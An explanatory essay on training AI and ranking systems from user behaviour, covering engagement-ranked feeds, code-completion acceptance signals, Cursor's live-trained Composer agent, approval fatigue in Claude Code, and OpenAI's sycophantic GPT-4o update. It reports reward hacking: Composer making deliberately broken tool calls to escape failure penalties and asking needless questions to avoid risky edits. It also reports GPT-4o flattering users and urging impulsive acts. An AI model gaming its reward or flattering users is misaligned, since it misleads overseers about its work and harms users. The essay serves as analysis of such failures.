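Users' recent likes and comments skewed more toward people of their own race than their feeds did. People of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten posts that users had liked or commented on. The last figure comes from only 102 people, who could respond only to posts that Facebook had chosen to show them.

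The difference between the two algorithms could have other explanations, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. The algorithms do different jobs, and nobody outside the company knows exactly what data they learn from. Own-race friends may also be closer friends. The gap remained for posts from people outside the family, but that doesn't rule out close friendship as an explanation. The ratings also differed, because for suggested friends the researchers asked how familiar the person was, not whether the user wanted to add them. Equal ranking therefore doesn't show that the suggestions matched what people wanted. The sample was young (26.6 on average) and about two-thirds female, although reweighting it to resemble the country gave similar results.

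### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people want what engagement ranking gives them. At the time, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the users followed, mixed the two sets, and asked them about every tweet.

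Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of whom to follow. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations, and a plus sign means a higher value under engagement ranking.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
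| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking was only slightly better than a plain list of recent tweets at showing users what they said they wanted, and it was worse for political tweets. The study didn't measure whether people had engaged out of habit, so it supports the two-selves account only indirectly. Someone may think carefully before replying to an infuriating tweet and still wish they hadn't seen it.

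Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the feed had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Readers felt no better about their political opponents after seeing the re-ranked feed than after seeing Twitter's.

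A preference for one's own group isn't always a habit that reflection would correct. On Facebook, people's ratings showed almost no preference for their own race, but on Twitter their stated wishes favoured their own political side. Milli and colleagues had only 20 tweets per person, half of them picked for engagement, and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell considerably without the extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

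### The case for trusting behaviour

People don't always know what they want or report it truthfully in surveys. Someone who says she wants documentaries may get more from the comedies she watches. Agan and colleagues concede that a stated preference may only be what a person says to placate a surveyor. Some clicks are also more deliberate than survey answers. *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools for shaping one's own feed, notes that some users change their behaviour on purpose to steer the algorithm.

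Engagement ranking also keeps people coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people, most of them from large platforms, along with published research and leaked company documents. Several platforms kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time on the platforms and returned less often. In a 2020 experiment, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

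Users can often switch off the algorithm, but few do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users have done so. This is weak evidence that the rest are satisfied with it, because people seldom change settings. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

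The first film experiment is the best evidence against this defence. It rushed participants chosen at random, so the two groups should have had the same tastes, including hidden ones, but the rushed group favoured own-group names more. This might still have been a sensible shortcut, since a person with no time to read reviews could take the name as a clue to shared taste. But a system that has the film's genre and rating needs that clue less.

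The Facebook results do less to rule out hidden preferences. Users who rated posts from both groups equally may have been reluctant to admit a preference, although none of the 50 users the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race. Agan and colleagues argue that such reluctance would have affected the friend suggestions too. But users rated those only for familiarity, so they had little reason to hide their true answers.

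### Watch time, return visits and quality scores

YouTube was among the first platforms to move away from clicks. In 2012 it began ranking videos by a mixture of clicks and watch time, and it reported that clicks fell at first but more people came back in the long run. Using watch time penalises videos with misleading titles that viewers abandon after ten seconds. It does not penalise moreish content, which in Kleinberg's model increases time on the platform. In 2016 YouTube changed its recommendations again to "focus on satisfaction", according to a spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019), and it now measures satisfaction partly through surveys.

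Return visits should be a better guide, since, in the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app. But they don't show how much a visit is worth. The user in the example keeps coming back whether a visit is worth 7 or 1, and leaves only when its value falls below zero. Real people may also open an app out of habit.

Platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for instance by whether it is clickbait. Cunningham and colleagues give two cases where the benefits of these scores took months or years to appear. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and then grew. Facebook removed many quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. Platforms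 typically test a new feature for only a week or two before launching it, and a test that short would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

Workshop participants also found that actions which take effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, are usually better predictors of whether someone will return. Agan and colleagues propose comparing more and less automatic actions to estimate what people would choose on reflection. Suppose people linger on posts from their own group 10 percentage points more often than on other posts, and comment on them 6 points more often, and lingering is three times as automatic as commenting. A straight line through these two points, extended to an action with no automatic part, gives an advantage of 4 points. Measuring how automatic an action is would be hard, and the researchers haven't tested the method.

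### Surveys, and who answers them

The most direct correction is to ask users about individual items, with questions such as whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. Because few people answer, the platforms train a model to predict everyone else's answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation. Even predictions this weak can help when a platform ranks billions of posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

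Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent version for short videos. Facebook asks randomly chosen users, "How well does this video match your interests?" (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). Meta reports that the resulting model improved both engagement and satisfaction. *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports that Meta's older signals identified what people wanted to see with 48.3% precision, and that the survey model raised this to 63.2%. If Meta measured precision against survey answers, this improvement shows only that the model predicts those answers better.

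Even when a platform picks survey recipients at random, those who reply may not be representative. Suppose 60% of viewers are glad they watched video A, and those who regret it are twice as likely to answer. Only 43% of the answers will then be favourable. If half of video B's viewers are glad they watched it and both groups answer equally often, it gets 50% and ranks above video A, even though a smaller share of its viewers are glad they watched. A platform can correct for age groups or countries that answer less often, using the same weighting that search engines apply to clicks, but this doesn't work for people who stay silent because of what they would have said. Meta lists bias in how it samples and delivers its surveys among the problems it still has to reduce.

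Survey answers can also be default responses. Workshop participants said it is hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Milli and colleagues included attention checks and excluded people who failed them, but they couldn't rule out that rating 20 tweets in a row had tired the remaining participants.

Buttons such as "see less like this" let people object without waiting for a survey. Meta has found that people sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of that kind. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use controls other than choosing whom to follow, and some use them to suppress posts by people they oppose. Even so, when Facebook trained a model on negative feedback and added its predictions to the ranking, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral posts fell by 8–10%.

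### Changing the feed for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested alternatives that rely on neither clicks nor surveys. They used a browser extension to change the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit users for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five others, which, for example, promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable sources. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

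Earlier results on X are mixed. Stray and colleagues cite two studies. In a ten-day experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, demoting hostile political posts narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points. In a 2026 study, Gauthier and colleagues switched users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in the gap.

Reranking the feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. If the platforms had already tuned their feeds perfectly for engagement, any other ranking should have reduced the time spent on all three. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so these figures leave out phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

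Survey responses in the study fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 in the final round, although the people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. Those who answered reported slightly worse experiences under the new rankings, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline was largest for added news and for posts that challenged political stereotypes, perhaps because these replaced posts that people valued. The ranking that added news was also one of only two that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. A platform that chose rankings by reported experience would have dropped it, while one that looked only at time spent on X would probably have kept it.

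## Code completion and coding agents trained on what developers accept

A code completion tool shows a suggestion in grey at the cursor, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. The software logs this response within seconds, long before anyone runs the code, when a wrong line may fail a test or crash the program.

A programmer who isn't paying attention may accept or reject a code suggestion. Someone absorbed in a problem may type past it, which the log records as a rejection, while someone in a hurry may press Tab and move on, which the log records as an acceptance. A hospital doctor's default response to an alert is nearly always to close it, but a programmer's inattention can make a suggestion look either worse or better than it is.

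### Hiding suggestions that programmers would reject

Developers of completion tools first used acceptance data to decide when not to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found a filter in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's completion tool. It calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15%. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain guess that GitHub had trained the filter to predict acceptance.

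Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, built a more elaborate filter from two weeks of Copilot use by 535 programmers at Microsoft. They began by working out when a suggestion saves time. Let V be the time it takes to check a suggestion, L the wait for it to appear, W the time to write the code by hand, E the time to edit an accepted suggestion and p the chance of acceptance. If the tool shows the suggestion, the programmer spends V + L + pE + (1 − p)W on average. If it doesn't, the programmer spends W. Showing it therefore saves time only if

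p > (V + L) / (W − E)

If a programmer takes 3 seconds to check a suggestion, 5 to edit it after accepting it and 20 to write the code by hand, and suggestions appear without a wait, the tool should show only those with at least a 20% chance of acceptance. The formula doesn't account for mistakes that nobody notices. A programmer who presses Tab without reading spends no time on checking and, at first, none on editing, so careless acceptance appears to save the most time.

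The researchers could not predict well how long programmers would take to check a suggestion, so their filter uses only predicted acceptance. It first checks the code and the programmer's recent responses. If those are enough to decide against showing a suggestion, it doesn't generate one. Otherwise, it generates a suggestion and then decides whether to show it. On past data, one setting hid 25.3% of the suggestions that Copilot had shown, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Hiding suggestions at random would have given 77.5%, the overall rejection rate. Out of every 1,000 suggestions, the filter would hide 253, including 13 of the 225 that programmers accepted.

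Out of 1,000 suggestions, a more aggressive setting would hide 529, including 46 that programmers would have accepted. This would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 38%. The paper gives the new rate as 45.6% and says this is probably an overestimate. It is too high because the paper's formula deducts too few of the lost acceptances. Nobody used the filter during the study, but GitHub later added a minimal version to Copilot.

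Training coding tools on what developers accept is fairly safe. A programmer who misses a good suggestion has to type a line, which is less serious than the harm a patient may suffer if a doctor misses a good warning.

Mozannar and Bansal's team also found strong evidence that acceptance depends on more than the code. In an earlier study, they asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they were doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared, such as checking the suggestion, thinking about something else, or reading documentation. With these labels, a model predicted acceptance correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% without them. Ordinary logs don't contain this information, so a model trained on them may learn that a suggestion was bad when the programmer was simply busy.

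### Why predicted acceptance favours fragments

The same researchers expected that a tool using predicted acceptance to choose between suggestions would favour short ones. Suppose each line of a suggestion has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. A seven-line suggestion would then be entirely right only 48% of the time. A tool that maximises acceptance would offer only the first line, even when the other six would have saved more work.

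Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, based on the suggestion and the existing code. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point and checked which piece the model rated most likely to be accepted. When the model was given only a description of the problem, the highest-rated piece could be almost any length. When it was also given one or more lines of the solution, the highest-rated piece ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which is a word, part of a word or a symbol.

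Every piece was correct but incomplete, so the model was not avoiding errors. Copilot's suggestions may have been short, which could explain part of the preference. The problem can arise even with careful programmers, because someone who reads everything will still accept a correct first word more often than a long function that might go wrong halfway through.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a live test of a filter. With the filter, users accepted a larger share of the suggestions they saw, but the tool completed a smaller share of their code.

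### Cursor's reward for pressing Tab

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, went further and used acceptances to train the model that writes the suggestions. This model, called Tab, handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward with a simplified version:

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
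| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it shows a suggestion above that level and nothing below it. A developer who preferred a threshold of 40% would set the rewards at +0.6 and −0.4. Cursor's real reward also depends on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the file and suggest more, and on the size of the suggestion, which should reduce the incentive to offer fragments.

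Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method, a type of reinforcement learning. The calculation behind each update is valid only for data from the current version of the model, which researchers call on-policy data. If an update teaches the model to replace one kind of suggestion with another, the old log contains mostly responses to suggestions the model no longer makes, and few or none to the new kind. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and trains on their responses to it. One round took between an hour and a half and two hours.

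The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. Neither figure measures whether the code was correct. If people used the editor as much as before, the total number of acceptances hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, which the reward was designed to encourage. A surge in careless acceptances is therefore unlikely, though the mix of accepted suggestions could still have got worse.

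A suggestion's chance of being accepted also differs from its chance of being right. If programmers examine half of the suggestions and ignore the rest, a suggestion has to be right half the time to reach the 25% threshold. If they instead accept the rest without examining them, every suggestion exceeds the threshold, even useless ones.

### What the software records as a rejection

To train on rejections, a developer has to decide what counts as one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with an open-source plugin. The plugin reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. It therefore reports a rejection when a programmer reads a suggestion for eleven seconds before accepting it, or doesn't respond in time because they are answering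 the phone.

RLinf had too few real users to train on their responses, so in the reported run a language model scored each completion from 0 to 10. A small completion model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9. The run shows that the training software works, but not how the ten-second rule would affect a model.

When a suggestion appears matters a great deal. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, tested three ways of timing suggestions with nine developers over two months. They treated any rejection within 0.3 seconds as blind, meaning the developer could not have read the suggestion.

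| Timing | Suggestions accepted | Rejections that were blind |
|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| After a fixed pause (0.6 to 1.4 seconds) | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| After a pause that adapts to recent responses | 18.6% | 0.36% |

The adaptive version waits longer to show a suggestion when the developer has recently been rejecting them, and even longer when the developer seems to be debugging rather than writing new code. It is one of the few corrections in this field that change when people see a suggestion rather than how the software interprets their response.

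But blind rejections account for little of the improvement. Excluding them from the first row would raise acceptance only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Developers may also have seen many other suggestions without taking them in, or the suggestions may have improved because the tool had more finished code to work from after a pause. The three versions ran one after another, so the developers or their work could also have changed between versions.

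The way an editor displays suggestions can change the labels. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, count an unaccepted suggestion as dismissed only if the programmer explicitly dismisses it, and otherwise as ignored. In one test they kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing an ignored suggestion again in a different visual form. Dismissals per user fell by 22.4%, while acceptances did not change significantly. Training that penalised the model for each dismissal would have penalised it partly for a fault in the editor.

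None of these results measures fatigue. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) looked for a similar effect in ordinary typing. They found no evidence that acceptance depended on how many suggestions a person had already seen. But their study had only nine participants, too few to rule out such an effect, and the participants copied out short sentences, which is less tiring than a day of programming.

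### Clover's deliberately wrong suggestions

Careless acceptances are harder to spot than blind rejections, since a quick Tab may come from someone who recognised the right line at once. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for careless acceptances by planting wrong suggestions. Their tool, Clover, offers one line of code at a time, and some lines don't fit what the programmer is doing. A student who needs to increase a counter might see a line that decreases it.

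Fifty-five students in an introductory programming course at Temple University used Clover for up to an hour on a single problem, without knowing that some of the suggested lines were planted. Students who accepted more suggestions with Tab also accepted more of the planted ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

This correlation is partly built in, because both measures count acceptances. Suppose one student accepts 80% of all suggestions and another accepts 20%, and neither reads any of them. The first will fail more checks because she presses Tab more often. If both students read the suggestions, and each is 10 percentage points less likely to accept a planted line than an ordinary one, the student who accepts more will still fail more checks. Comparing each student's acceptance of planted lines with the same student's acceptance of ordinary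 ones would better show whether students were reading.

The correlation shows that the students who pressed Tab most also let through the most wrong lines. A tool trained on acceptances would get much of its positive feedback from these students, because they accept more suggestions.

On average, students accepted 17 suggestions with Tab and left them unchanged, and accepted almost 18 more but edited them immediately. Clover counts the edited ones as rejections, but a simpler log would count all 35 as acceptances. Some students may also have accepted a line first and checked it later by running the program. That could explain why failed checks correlated only weakly (−0.17) with the number of tests that a student's finished program passed. With 55 students, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance.

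The time students spent looking at suggestions was no better guide to their attention. Those who looked longer tended to fail slightly fewer checks (correlation −0.26), but an expert may need only a moment to spot a wrong line, while a confused beginner may stare at it for a long time. Students took 12.2 seconds on average to respond in any way, so RLinf's ten-second limit would have recorded some of their considered acceptances as rejections.

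### Acceptance and getting the work done

The most direct test of acceptance is whether the tools programmers accept most also help them most. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many programming tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, some had a chat assistant and some had code completion from one of three models.

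| Model | Completions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds faster |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds slower |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds faster |

The times are relative to those of people who had no help, who averaged 400 seconds per task. Each model's figure combines results from people who used it for completion and people who used its chat version. A company that chose between the two CodeLlama models by acceptance would have picked the smaller one, which didn't save any time.

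The study was too small to be conclusive. The difference in acceptance between the CodeLlama models was not statistically significant, and neither was the time saved with the larger one. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished. Still, a product team that ranked models by acceptance could easily choose the wrong one based on differences of this size.

More than half of the people who used the larger CodeLlama model for completion complained that it didn't seem to understand the context, which is a reason for disliking it that had nothing to do with fatigue. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. A tool can irritate people most of the time and still save them work with the few suggestions they keep. People were also 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one that appeared on its own, which is more evidence that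 acceptance depends on whether someone is ready to look.

GitHub has used developers' responses less directly in training. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) describes rewarding GitHub's model with scores from a large language model that judges each suggestion against written criteria. The November 2025 version showed developers suggestions 24.5% less often and raised the acceptance rate by 26.5%. These figures are very similar to Cursor's, although GitHub's reward did not come directly from acceptances. Fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate therefore don't show, on their own, what a model has learned.

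For the newer Copilot model, Gong, Liggett and colleagues used developers' responses to adjust the judge. They compared its verdicts with earlier acceptances and rejections, had an AI agent revise the judge's instructions to reduce the disagreements, and repeated this for 24 rounds. Developers' habits can still influence the model this way, but each response affects it much less directly than in Cursor's reward. The team also tried picking training examples by fixed rules based on recorded outcomes, but this did not improve the results. The rules let in weak edits and left out useful ones, so the researchers had a language model check each example.

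### Composer, an agent trained on live use

A coding agent responds to a request by reading files, running commands and editing several parts of a program, rather than only finishing a line. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trained its agent, Composer, on the responses of real users.

Coding agents are trained largely in simulated environments, where software can set the tasks and run the tests. Cursor also trains on real sessions, reasoning that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. In each round, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

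In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, edits that persisted in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the average delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the two smaller changes could be chance. The faster responses might also explain some of the drop in complaints.

The same report describes two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software, for example to open a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because Cursor would then discard the example and the failure would not be penalized.

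If a success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1, an agent with a 30% chance of success loses 0.4 points on average by trying. It loses none if it makes a broken call and the software discards the example. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward, asking never became worse than attempting a difficult edit. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward, after which the share stabilised.

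Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, but this is intentional, because the user didn't ask for a suggestion and often the right choice is not to make one. A Composer user has asked for work, so a zero reward for doing nothing gives the agent a way to avoid that work.

Both cases came from errors in how Cursor turned events into rewards, and could have occurred even if every user had read every line. The report contains no evidence that Composer learned to exploit careless users.

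Jackson and Trapani's team argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get things done and complain when the agent fails them. This argument works well for failures that users notice. Cursor caught the needless questions because one of its own measures fell. But an agent that learned to write plausible code with hidden faults could produce more persistent edits and fewer complaints, so it would look like an improvement on those measures. Tests that don't depend on users' reactions, such as those Cursor runs before each release, might reveal the faults.

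Cursor has continued to add rewards by hand as problems appear. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. The developers also watched for behaviour they had not anticipated. At one stage, the model began putting long passages of its reasoning into code comments.

### Code that stays because nobody reads it

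Measuring whether a suggestion stays in the code has a clear advantage over measuring whether it was accepted, because a programmer may press Tab just to see how a suggestion looks and then delete it. *The RealHumanEval* checked whether each accepted completion was still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Completions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama model lasted more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama model. Time saved followed the same pattern, but acceptance rates did not.

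Copilot's developers saw a similar gap between what programmers accepted and what they kept. Gong, Liggett and colleagues measured how many accepted characters remained after 30 seconds and after five minutes. In one live test, a new model had no significant effect on the number of acceptances, but users kept 13.3% fewer characters after 30 seconds and 11.6% fewer after five minutes. Counting acceptances alone would have missed this drop, though it doesn't necessarily mean the code was worse, because shorter suggestions would also reduce the number of characters kept.

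However, persistence also depends on attention, because faulty code stays in a program until someone notices the fault. Suppose half of the accepted suggestions are faulty, and within five minutes programmers recheck a fifth of all accepted suggestions and remove the faulty ones among them. After five minutes, 90% of the suggestions remain, although only 50% were correct. If tests and code review later remove half of the remaining faulty ones, 70% remain, which is closer to the share that were correct.

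Waiting longer therefore makes persistence closer to an outcome label. But a longer wait also means that more good code disappears for unrelated reasons, such as a change of plan. A company that releases a new model every five hours can't wait for next month's bug reports before each release, though it could combine the quick signal with a slower one. Cursor does not state how long an edit must last to count as persistent.

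Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result rather than a single edit. That may be true when the result is easy to test. But users may find a change to thirty files much harder to judge, and more of them may accept it because it appears to work.

Al Awad and colleagues suggest other measures, including how much people change a suggestion after accepting it, whether the program compiles and how long the whole task takes. Compilation doesn't depend on the programmer's attention, although plenty of wrong code compiles. The Copilot team already uses a compilation check in training, giving no reward to an edit that stops code from compiling.

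### How often people approve an agent's requests

Agents can also ask permission before they act. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each command or file change. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 93% of these requests, according to an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a perfectly careful user might approve 97% or more, and a high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading.

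A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic found that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89%, and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

The decline over a session comes closest to measuring alert fatigue of anything in these programming studies, but it has other possible explanations. Someone who has seen fifty harmless requests has some reason to expect the next to be harmless too, and the testers who reached fifty may have been less cautious from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with the classifier. Still, a decline to 5% is large, and the low catch rate even at the start of a session suggests that many testers did not read the commands closely, or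 did not recognise the danger when they did.

Anthropic published these figures to explain a change in the agent's supervision, not its training, but they also show that approval would be a poor training label. Late in a session, people approved about 95% of dangerous commands, and users approve about 97% of all commands. A model trained on such responses would get almost the same signal for dangerous commands as for commands in general.

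Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of these plans, a much higher rate than for individual requests. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests by reflex. That fits the figures, but plans probably also need changing more often than routine commands do. Either way, a response to a plan is likely to contain more information than an approval that almost everyone gives.

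As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it approve all its own actions. In an early 2026 Anthropic study, summarised by jc-aiwiki, new users did this in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 or more sessions did it in over 40%. Anthropic acknowledges that some experienced users may always have preferred this and only later found the setting, according to the text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

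The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they tended to step in during complex tasks or when something looked unusual. If so, they had stopped checking every step and were concentrating on the places where mistakes were most likely. This kind of uneven attention does the least harm to a ranking.

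If a developer trained on these sessions, interruptions would be more useful than approvals, because interrupting takes some effort and users usually have a reason for it. But in the longest sessions the agent now works for more than 45 minutes at a stretch, and a user who doesn't interrupt may be satisfied or may not be watching.

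## Chat assistants trained on users' ratings and reactions

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside their answers, and some also let users react with an emoji. Developers usually train these systems partly on the judgements of paid evaluators who follow written guidelines. Users' ratings cost nothing and come from the people the product is for, so OpenAI and Meta have also used them as a reward in training.

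A doctor usually has to respond to an alert before she can carry on, but a chatbot user who does nothing leaves the answer unrated. Someone who does rate an answer has at least noticed it, but may not have checked it. People may press thumbs-up because an answer is kind or agrees with them, and a system trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and tells them what they want to hear. These cases are evidence about quick ratings and a liking for agreeable answers, but nobody measured fatigue in any of them.

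### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

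OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

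OpenAI gives no weights, but made-up ones show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If ratings make up 15% of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.04 higher overall. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher. Two changes that each moved 15% of the weight to signals like user ratings would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer score higher.

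Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but the test's measures included thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will do well on a test that counts them.

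Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of the Times report, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success.

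### What OpenAI knew and what it guessed

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, that its tests looked good and that it had no release test for sycophancy. It is much less sure about the cause. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", writes that each change "may have played a part", and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs reward, the obvious way to find out how much it mattered.

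OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on "short-term feedback". It describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company trains its models, whereas the second account describes them as an additional signal. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, but it didn't explain the difference between the accounts.

ChatGPT was also validating people before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times report, says that in March the company's leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The new reward can't have caused those conversations. The April case is good evidence that a company can use ratings for both training and testing and miss a problem that some of its staff had sensed, but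 the earlier conversations make it weaker evidence that the ratings created the problem.

OpenAI then changed its release procedure. It said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

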